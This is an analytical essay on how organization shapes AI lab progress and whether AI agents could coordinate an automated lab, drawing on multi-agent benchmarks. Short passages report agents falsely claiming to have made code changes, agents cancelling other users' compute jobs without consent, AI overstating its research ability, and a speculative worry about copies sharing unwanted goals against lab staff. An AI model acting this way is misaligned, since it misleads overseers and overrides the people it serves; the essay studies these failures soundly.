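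A shortage of chips could have made DeepSeek more careful, since a lab that can't make up for an inefficient design by buying more chips has a strong reason to fix it. Letting researchers use chips without approval may also have helped, but nobody outside the company seems to have measured the effect. The labs are also not independent of each other. The Financial Times' sources compared parts of Meta's Muse Spark to DeepSeek's latest model, so DeepSeek's research may have contributed to Meta's recovery.

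### Google's recovery and the 2026 change of leadership

When Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). The former Brain researcher predicted that the clash of cultures would cancel out any gain. Google's Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025. This is some evidence that the merger helped, but Google had so many chips and good researchers that it might have caught up anyway.

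Love, Ghaffary and colleagues reported in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that the merger also left researchers working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both.

By the summer of 2026, Google had fallen behind again and delayed its flagship model. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, a republished Reuters report, drew on seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four said that Google had never fixed the structural problems that first put it behind. Two said that areas such as coding got too little compute because supply was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed.

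On August 5, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him, left to start a company.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the change would speed up Google's work and let Hassabis concentrate on the larger questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Pichai said Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". Neither message mentioned a dispute over chips, but executives rarely criticize each other in messages that the company publishes, so the omission isn't evidence against one.

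Two days later, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave a much harsher explanation, accusing Google of allocating compute poorly and lacking conviction about building the best model. They estimated that Google would sell Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs it shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. They thought Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won an internal fight for control of the chips. This is commentary, based partly on private estimates that the firm sells to subscribers. There is some other evidence of a dispute, since a Reuters source said Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease tensions with DeepMind over TPUs.

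Even if the estimate is right, selling the chips may have been a sensible decision. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and forecast $120 billion of TPU sales by the end of 2027. A company that wants profit might accept a weaker model in exchange for those sales. DeepMind researchers could reasonably be angry about the decision, but it would show that Google had different priorities from OpenAI, not that Google was worse at pursuing its own.

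SemiAnalysis also said that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero" and that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. The second claim now looks wrong. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google said that Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 61. Neon also came first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, although Reuters' sources had said that Google neglected coding.

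The August reorganization probably deserves little credit for this. Google was already developing Gemini 4, and its first model came out only eight weeks after the announcement. Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, so he was in charge when Gemini 3 took the lead, when SemiAnalysis ranked Google eighth or ninth, and when Neon came third. Google ranked eighth or ninth partly because its flagship was missing. A lab's position can change a lot in a year under the same technical leader, so a single ranking is weak evidence of how well the lab is organized.

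### What would separate the explanations

The labs' internal records may contain some of the missing evidence, but the rest would require experiments that no lab has much reason to run.

| Case | What organization could explain | What else could explain it | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and GPT-3 | Scattered chips and rewards for academic papers | Doubts about scaling, and less to gain commercially | Proposals for very large language models from before GPT-3, with managers' reasons for refusing them |
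| Meta, 2025–2026 | Untested designs and nobody to choose between them, then stronger leadership | Too little compute for early experiments, then new staff and many more chips | Staff warnings about Behemoth, and a trial of the new team with the compute Llama 4 had |
| DeepSeek | Careful joint design and easy access to chips | Other labs' published work, and pressure from scarce compute | Its total compute, including failures, and results from a lab with the same chips but stricter approval |
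| Google, 2023–2026 | A merger that pooled resources, followed by disputes among project leaders | More chips, a decision to sell chips, and the timing of releases | Each project's share of TPUs by quarter, compared with its later test results |

### Who gets there first, and how fast the field moves

Organization can affect which lab makes an advance first without much changing when the advance arrives. Suppose lab A would discover a method in month 12 and lab B in month 18. If poor organization delays A by a year, B makes the discovery first and the field gets it only six months late. If better organization brings A's discovery forward to month 8, the field gets it four months early. If a weakness delays both labs by a year, the field gets it a year late.

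The cases make it plausible that organization affects which lab achieves a result first. Google had the means to build GPT-3, but OpenAI built it, and what Google's labs rewarded plausibly explains at least part of why. The evidence that organization affects the speed of the whole field is weaker. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within months of o1, but some of them may have been close already, while others may have needed OpenAI to show that it could be done. OpenAI's willingness to keep funding reasoning would have sped up the field much more if other labs needed that demonstration than if they were already close.

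The unusual freedom Google Brain gave its researchers may have helped the field but hurt Google. They published a great deal, including the transformer paper in 2017. A former Brain researcher argues that this work helped the field of language processing grow, and that Google then failed to turn its early lead into products. A stricter and more secretive Brain might have helped Google build GPT-3 first, but OpenAI and DeepSeek would then have had less published work to build on.

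## Which of this work would remain if the researchers were AI systems

How much social and organizational work automation would remove depends on what causes that work. AI systems would have no promotions to earn by publishing prestigious papers, so a lab that used them as researchers might avoid one of the habits that may have kept Google from building GPT-3 first. But the lab would still have a limited number of chips, and changes to its models could still conflict.

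### Four causes of the work

Some of this work exists because resources are scarce and teams compete for the same chips. Some exists because tasks interact. For example, sparse attention and a new data mix can each improve a model alone but make it worse together. Scattered knowledge also creates work, because a data engineer who needs to know about a weakness in the attention mechanism may never meet the researcher who noticed it. So do conflicting interests, which can lead a researcher to hide a promising result from a senior colleague who might take it over.

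A single disagreement can have several of these causes. An AI system in charge of standard attention would have no career to defend, but it might still object to sparse attention because it had information its colleagues lacked.

Suppose a lab could copy its workers, they could read each other's records, and none of them had a career to protect.

| Cause | Example in a lab today | With AI workers |
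|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources | Two teams want the same 1,000 chips | Remains, and the workers now need chips too |
| Interacting tasks | Two changes that work alone clash in the main model | Remains, though agents could investigate clashes faster |
| Scattered knowledge | A team lead leaves a small weakness out of a summary | Shrinks, but somebody still has to read the records |
| Conflicting interests | A researcher exaggerates a result to get chips | Largely disappears if the agents really share a goal |

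Copying AI researchers would end some shortages of expertise. Nobody would have to wait months for the specialist who writes fast chip software, because the lab could run another copy. But each copy needs chips to run on. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and its 1,000 agents occupy 10,000 of them, leaving 90 chips per agent for experiments. If the lab doubles the number of agents, only 80,000 chips remain for experiments, or 40 per agent, so the lab would have more ideas but a longer queue to test them.

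### Patel's fully automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dean and Shazeer, describes a company in which AI systems do every job. Patel developed the idea with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The workers he describes are successors to today's models and can do basically anything a person can.

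He first argues that a company could spend heavily on training one AI engineer as good as Dean or Shazeer, because it would pay for the training only once and could then run a million copies. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together. Management would change even more. Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of him, which could review every code change and plan every product according to one vision.

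Patel describes a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned through summaries, changes to its own parameters, or internal representations that the models exchange directly instead of using words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

He also thinks the firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your aims rather than their own. But he expects this problem to get worse between the AI managers and the outside shareholders, who would know far less than the managers.

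If Patel is right, such a firm would largely get rid of scattered knowledge and conflicting interests, but compute would still be scarce. He suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running mega-Sundar, and imagines it with five minutes of data-centre time left to compare strategies. The firm would have to divide its compute between planning and everything else, and Patel leaves open how it would do this. A board might choose between simulated one-year plans, or departments might compete for capital and compute, much as teams in labs now compete for chips, with more going to the successful ones.

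One of Patel's own footnotes weakens the claim about miscommunication. He suggests that agents may do better to keep communicating in tokens, because compressing what they know forces them to work out what matters. But compression also leaves things out, as when the team lead's weekly summary omitted the warning about packed documents.

### When AI moves decisions to the centre

Patel assumes that one mind could direct a whole firm. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind could direct a whole economy, because much of the knowledge needed for good decisions is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents a model of when AI would change that.

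The basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. The parties first decide who will own the assets, such as the ovens. Each then puts effort into something that a contract can't specify, such as learning what local customers like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a formula that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager who owns the ovens could do some business without headquarters, and so has a stronger bargaining position and more reason to make the effort.

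Two numbers determine the result. The first, λ, is at least 1 and measures how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs the assets together. The second, α, is between 0 and 1 and measures the fraction of that effort's value the manager could get alone.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who has one asset and the help of headquarters. If the managers own the assets, this effort brings them v/6 through the partnership with headquarters and αv/2 through what they could do alone. If headquarters owns everything, they get λv/6 and have nothing to fall back on. The rest of their reward comes from all three parties working together and is the same either way. Central ownership therefore motivates the managers more when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

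λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership always motivates headquarters more, so it gives the better total result whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition holds when λ exceeds 1.6. Central ownership can still be better below that threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

This version assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If nobody can transfer that knowledge, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the managers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the managers should own the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion. AI could reverse that conclusion by turning local knowledge into records and model parameters that headquarters can copy.

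Headquarters also has to process what it receives. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their assets, the condition, for managers who are all alike, becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and an α of 0.2, central ownership is justified only if λ exceeds about 1.24 when headquarters can handle all ten assets, about 2.5 when it can handle five, and about 6.2 when it can handle two. AI that raises K, the number of assets headquarters can handle, therefore makes central ownership much easier to justify.

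A lab's main training run seems to suit central control. Shazeer said that changes fail to work together about half the time, which suggests a high λ. An attention mechanism is worth little without the rest of the model, which suggests a low α. But a researcher testing an idea on eight chips needs hardly anyone else. AI might therefore tighten central control of the main model and leave small experiments to whichever agent thought of them.

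However, the managers in the model need an incentive to work hard. An AI agent that worked equally hard whoever owned the assets wouldn't need ownership as an incentive. The main disadvantage of central control in the model would disappear, leaving only the limits on what headquarters can know and process. The model also rules out deals between two managers without headquarters, which favours central control. In a lab, two teams whose changes conflict can often resolve the conflict themselves.

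Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local agents. A local agent can react before a distant one receives the signal, and no contract can anticipate everything that might happen. They add that current AI does worse in rare situations with little data. They still expect AI to centralize decisions significantly. But frontier research consists largely of situations with little past data, so its decisions may be among the harder ones to centralize.

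### One goal, different information

In *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 3* (1958) and other work, Marschak and Radner developed a theory of groups whose members have no conflict of interest. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. An optimist would expect a lab run by copies of one model to be close to such a team.

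Suppose two agents each develop a change to the main model. Each change has an independent 1/2 chance of working, and each agent knows only whether its own change works. One working change adds 3 to the value of the model. If both changes work and both go in, they clash and the model loses 2. Both agents want the best possible model.

| Which changes work | Chance | Each agent merges whatever works | Only the first agent may merge | They communicate and merge one |
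|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second | 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1/4 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Expected gain** | | **1** | **1.5** | **2.25** |

The agents have the same goal, but they get less than half of the possible gain if each does what looks best. A fixed rule that only the first agent may merge raises the expected gain from 1 to 1.5 without communication.

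A single message between the agents raises it by 0.75, to 2.25. The first agent merges its change if the change works, then tells the second agent whether it merged. If sending, reading and waiting for the message would lose more than the 0.75 gained, the lab should keep the fixed rule.

The agents don't have to persuade each other, because neither has reason to doubt the other's reports. Suppose instead that each agent gets credit only when its own change goes in, so both always claim success. Their claims no longer help the lab choose, and if it picks a change at random, it gets a working one half the time. If a broken change adds nothing, the expected gain falls by 0.75, back to 1.5. Much of the arguing in a human lab, such as asking how many versions of a test a researcher ran, is an attempt to recover that loss.

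A team with a common goal still has to divide its resources. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979), Arrow and Radner studied a team in which one manager divides resources among many processes, each with its own local manager. In one arrangement, the resource manager has full information and the local managers know only about their own processes. A lab could organize AI agents similarly, with one agent dividing the chips after reading all the agents' results and the others deciding how to run their own experiments.

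### Where copies would still differ

Copies of one model start with the same parameters, but each then reads different files and runs different experiments. If one of 10,000 agents spends the day tracing a bug in the training data, the other 9,999 have no information about the bug until they read that agent's report.

Suppose each of these agents writes a million tokens a day, for a total of 10 billion. If every agent read everything, they would read 100 trillion tokens a day. A central agent could do the reading for all of them, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say a model can consider at most roughly 200,000 to 1 million tokens at once. Even with a million, the central agent could consider only 100 tokens, or a few sentences, from each agent's day at once.

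Better search would help, but an agent needs some idea of what to look for, and the data engineer in the earlier example had no reason to ask about packed documents. The lab could also train the central model on all the records, as Patel suggests. That would take more compute, and the model would lack the newest results until training finished.

Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the two agents might think so similarly that their changes either both work or both fail. Communicating would then give an expected gain of only 1.5, the same as the fixed rule, because the second agent never succeeds when the first fails. If they didn't communicate and each merged its change whenever it worked, the expected result would be a loss of 1.

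Shared mistakes would weaken checking as well. If one reviewer misses 20% of bugs, adding a second whose misses are independent lowers that to 4%, but adding a copy that misses the same bugs leaves it at 20%. The lab could train its agents differently from one another so that they made different mistakes, but they would then have less in common and need to explain more to each other.

Copies with identical parameters can still have different aims, because an agent's aim depends partly on its instructions. If the lab tells one copy to raise the mathematics score and another to reduce the cost of processing long texts, they may compete for the same chips. If training rewards each agent for finishing its own task, each could learn to exaggerate its chances of success. The lab could instead reward all of them for the quality of the final model, but an individual agent could learn very little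 from that single result about whether its own work had helped.

The economist Groves noted that team theory has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. He then used its methods to study organizations whose employees may have quite different objectives, particularly when leaders lack the information to monitor them. The people running a lab with 10,000 agents would certainly lack some of that information. David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research, "but it will claim otherwise". So a lab may have to check what its agents report even though they have no careers to advance.

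*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a more speculative worry from a July 2025 expert workshop. Several participants raised the possibility that AI systems could accidentally acquire unwanted goals during training and use automated research to pursue them. If all the copies had the same unwanted goal, they might cooperate very well with each other but conflict with the people who run the lab.

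### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. That would multiply intellectual labour by 900, while compute for experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate. The copies would run on extra chips, so the scenario leaves out competition between the copies and experiments for chips.

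The researchers guessed that AI would progress about 2 to 20 times as fast, though they were very unsure. Most thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. If the 900-fold increase counted in full, those speedups would imply, by Amdahl's law, that 5% to 50% of the research process wouldn't speed up at all.

The interviewer also asked how much faster work would go if companies divided chips and people better among teams. The answers differed enormously:

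| Researcher | Expected gain from better allocation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | About as much as having no bugs, or 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 10 to 100 times, with a very wide range of possibilities |
| 4 | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 5% |

Those who expected small gains argued that companies already put a lot of effort into using their chips well. One researcher who expected large gains said that executives can become information bottlenecks and that parts of a company may do work of doubtful value. AI workers might solve this because they could provide more supervisors, or because many of them would share the same parameters. But the researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run despite these problems. If so, better allocation could prevent a lot of wasted work but speed up progress much less.

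One interviewee worried that the copies might "create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code, as happens when companies add too many engineers. With 30 copies of everyone, a lab of 100 people would have 3,000 workers, and the number of possible pairs of workers would rise from 4,950 to about 4.5 million.

Forethought found the five interviewees through its interviewer's professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers are a reasonable guide to what insiders thought might hold back an automated lab, but their estimates of the benefit from better allocation range from almost nothing to 100 times, which is too wide to establish its size.

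### How broad the abilities would have to be

In Forethought's scenario, the copies had every skill of the people they replaced. People disagree about whether AI systems would need all those skills to automate research.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark argues that strong coding and research skills might be almost enough to automate AI research. He describes most progress in AI as a cycle in which people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. He calls much of this "meat and potatoes" engineering and thinks that insights as important as the transformer are rare. AI systems could therefore keep improving themselves without being very creative, though more slowly than if they had original ideas. In May 2026 he estimated a 60% or higher chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the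 end of 2028. He was less sure how much research AI could automate than how much engineering.

Clark also says that AI systems are learning to manage, since products such as Claude Code let one agent supervise several others. This is weak evidence that they could run a lab, because an agent that assigns parts of one project doesn't have to turn down a good project to free resources for a better one, or decide when a line of research has failed too often to continue.

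Owen's 2024 interviews with researchers for Epoch AI give Clark's view a little more support. The researchers thought AI would need better reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty before it could automate their work, and they didn't list persuasion. But few of them were managers, and open-ended planning already covers part of choosing a direction.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) says that labs might automate AI research before other professions because every serious lab wants to automate its own work and can record its researchers and train models to imitate them. It also says that taste will be hard to train, because good evidence about an idea may arrive long after someone proposes it. A lab that does three large pretraining runs a year can run thousands of small coding tasks in an afternoon, but it gets only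 three results a year on its biggest integration decisions.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett take the opposite view from Clark. They argue that research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. Full automation would probably also require AI to coordinate with human teams, operate ordinary software, manage long projects and handle physical equipment. They conclude that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

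Erdil and Barnett's example of medical scientists makes their case look stronger than it is for AI research. Medical scientists handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples, whereas AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett also relied on their own classification of the tasks. Their point about long projects applies much better to AI labs, where somebody has to keep a training effort coherent for a year or more. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil defended a forecast of about 30 years for AI that could do everything a remote worker does. A lab might automate its research much sooner if the research needs only some of those abilities.

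Toner and colleagues rank the work by difficulty, from engineering through experiments and ideas to "strategy and leadership", which includes setting direction and deciding priorities. They say full automation would require AI to do even the hardest of these, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or leadership. They also think that high levels of automation would probably require AI to handle "messy" tasks, which can involve vague instructions, a lot of context, other people and no clear measure of success. Even if AI quickly got better at coding, people could still be doing these tasks at about the same speed as before.

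But AI systems might not have to do every task human researchers do in order to replace them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and notes that AI systems might not need to write memos summarizing their findings if they could communicate in other ways. Erdil and Barnett's requirement that AI coordinate with human teams would also matter much less if few humans were left on the teams.

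The broad view is therefore most convincing for a lab that automates its research while people still control the chips. An agent with an excellent idea would have to explain it to a chief scientist who has 300 projects to review and has heard many confident claims. If the agent explained it badly, the idea might never get a large-scale test.

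## How well AI agents coordinate and persuade

Researchers can partly test whether automating AI research would take more than technical skill. They give a group of agents a joint task and compare the result with what a single agent produces alone. An agent may be good at one part of coordination and bad at another, for example dividing a project sensibly but then failing to tell the others what it found. Results also vary between models, and several of the best-known studies used 2025 models that the labs have since replaced.

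### Dividing a task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind, the members worked separately and pooled their answers. In another, they debated as equals. The other two kinds had a leader, and in one of these the members could also message each other directly. Each team had about as much computing power as the single agent. The study covered nine models, none newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

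On financial analysis, teams with a leader averaged 63.1%, against 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could search different sources at once. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an object in the game takes only a few steps in a fixed order, and the leader made up work for the others, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see.

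Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, teams will stop helping on many tasks where they used to be useful, although harder tasks will take the place of those tasks. The 45% figure is rough because the formula behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in scores.

Skill at directing other agents also seems to depend on the model. A blog post, *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), reports that in Anthropic's tests on a search task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 12 points higher when it directed helpers running on Haiku, a cheaper model, than when it worked alone. It also directed the same helpers much better than a Sonnet model did. Search is an easy case because helpers looking in different places rarely interfere with each other.

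Adding agents to a team can also increase the number of tokens each one uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used fewer tokens in teams of about eight than in smaller or larger ones.

### Passing on what matters

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types in three groups. In the first group, the failure comes from the system's design, as when an agent loses the conversation history. In the second, agents work at cross purposes, and in the third, nobody properly checks the output. The team's published data now cover 1,642 runs, but the runs used models as old as GPT-4o, so the data are a better guide to how agents fail than to how often current agents fail.

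*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses the same data to estimate how often a handoff between agents goes wrong. In ChatDev, one of the systems, agents play the roles of people in a software company. A typical ChatDev run had 14 handoffs, and in 62% of runs the agents worked at cross purposes at some point. If each handoff fails independently, a single handoff works about 93% of the time (0.933^14 ≈ 0.38), so even a low error rate per handoff can spoil most long projects.

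Agents also have trouble combining facts that are spread among them. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a 2025 set of 65 problems in which the group has enough information to find the answer but each agent has only part of that information. Groups built from 15 different models often agreed on a wrong answer, and models that were bigger or reasoned better weren't reliably better at pooling what they knew.

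Human groups have the same weakness. A 2012 review of experiments found that they spent much more time on facts everyone already had than on facts only one member knew. The sparse attention researcher's observation about packed documents was a fact only one person knew. A lab that replaced its staff with agents might be no worse at sharing such facts, but HiddenBench gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

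### Acting on a partner's plan

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) is the clearest test of whether agents can work in parallel without interfering with each other. In each of its 652 programming tasks, two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. A pair succeeds only if the combined code passes the tests for both features.

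Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that wrote both features alone. The study also covered MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models. One of its examples went like this:

1. Agents A and B each receive a private copy of the code and a different feature to add. Neither can see the other's edits.
2. A announces that it will change a certain file and call a function that B is writing. B says exactly where it will insert its own code.
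3. A then writes its part as if B's code won't exist.
4. The benchmark's software tries to combine the two copies, and the merge fails.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely to find out why they failed. In 42%, as in this example, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered.

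The agents spent up to 20% of their steps talking to each other. This made them less likely to edit the same lines, especially if one sent a plan in its first turn. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases with such a plan and 51.5% of cases without one. But messages didn't significantly raise the success rate. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines without ever discussing what values their code should use.

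On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some of that decline is unavoidable if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If each feature's success were independent of the others, the two-agent result would imply that a feature works about 83% of the time, and all four would work about 47% of the time. The actual rate of 30% suggests that the agents interfered with each other more as the group grew.

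Newer models have also done poorly at cooperative video games. *OmniGameArena* (2026) paired each model with a copy of itself in two games. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.368 in one and 0.184 in the other, and Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse. Having an identical partner wasn't enough for the models to do well. However, they ranked in the same order as they did in single-player games, so the low scores may partly reflect poor skill at games rather than poor cooperation.

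Few tests isolate an agent's ability to work out what its partner knows. *ToMAS* (2026) tried to build one from the records Cemri and colleagues used for their classification, but produced only 39 usable questions.

### Skill, context or channel

In the CooperBench example, the software put each message into the recipient's next prompt, so A had B's information in its context and failed to use it. That looks like a lack of skill, but A couldn't look at B's code or test the two parts together before finishing, both of which human programmers would normally do.

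Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes models wary of claims they can't check. This wariness is sensible when a user may be lying, but unhelpful when a model can't see its partner's work. Better prompts helped only slightly, and letting the agents merge and test their code during the task might have helped more.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) separates the three explanations better. It tested up to five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks in which each agent acts for a different person. Team theory assumes a common goal, and these agents did not share one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists some failures that arise only when agents serve different people or hold private information. Cemri and colleagues' classification does not include these failures.

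Paliskara and colleagues compared each team against a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. The table shows their results for the two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

| Task | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
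| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients (share booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked) | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

In another task, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order. But that agent often placed the order before its messages arrived in the prompt, so it had the request in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without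 the block. Much of the fault was therefore in how the system delivered messages.

In the clinic, the problem was instead the agents' priorities, since they had the skill and usually the information. Some cases spread the facts about an urgent patient across several calls. When Opus 5's team missed one of these patients, at least one agent had all the facts by the end 80% of the time, and the agent that acted had them 57% of the time. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. With instructions to insist on a same-day visit and to act on what relatives said, the team did better than the coordinator.

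A short rule sometimes removed the whole gap, which is encouraging for anyone designing an automated lab. But people worked out the rules after studying the failures, and a rule that worked for one task did little for another. For example, giving a single lead control of the checkout hardly improved the group orders. A lab working on a new problem wouldn't know in advance which rule it needed.

### Competing for compute and a place in the release

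*Worse Together* includes a shared computing budget, a situation that resembles the dispute over chips in a lab. Each of 4 to 16 researchers had an agent with a list of jobs, and the overnight budget couldn't cover all the jobs. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget allowed 100 million. The agents could judge how much each job mattered only from what their researchers said about deadlines and consequences.

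As teams grew, most agents stopped taking part. With four users, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something during the night. With sixteen, 10% did, which is one or two agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Nobody seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first.

The GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without the owners' agreement about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such takeovers usually produced more value than others. A chief scientist who takes everyone's chips may likewise be right about the joint project, but the researchers who lost their jobs on the cluster would probably still object. These counts rely on another Claude model's judgement of whether the owner had agreed, which the study's researchers didn't check against human judgement.

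Teams did much better when Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that was told to get the most value out of the budget. The lead improved results in every version they tried. When teams with a lead were also told to rank jobs by value, they beat the single coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. Even sixteen is far fewer than the roughly 300 projects that OpenAI reviews.

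The code-merging task resembles, on a small scale, the freeze before a training run. Four agents each wanted a change accepted before a release deadline, and there wasn't time to test them all. For any two changes that went in, the team put the more valuable one first 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The coordinator did so at least 97% of the time. The agents didn't produce a good ranking by talking to each other, but they could follow one. When they learned the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 agents did well without a lead.

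Large groups of agents can still cooperate. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many agents worked together on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, and in a 2026 incident large groups of agents coordinated without instruction. The agents in both cases had a common goal. Agents in an automated lab would also have one if the lab rewarded them for the final model, but agents working for 16 different researchers might behave more like the ones in *Worse Together*.

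### Changing a view when the evidence changes

A group of agents can correct mistakes only if members with good evidence keep their position and the others listen. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from the others led the group to drop a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common either failure is.

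Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that mistakes do less damage in teams with a leader who checks the work. They estimated that mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a leader, but these figures measure the extra computation that went into coordination failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did, so having a leader probably helps much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 implies.

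### Persuading strangers

AI systems are much better at persuading people than these teamwork results might suggest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

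Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. After they practised against the same AI and saw what it would have written at each step, they were still 4.1 points behind.

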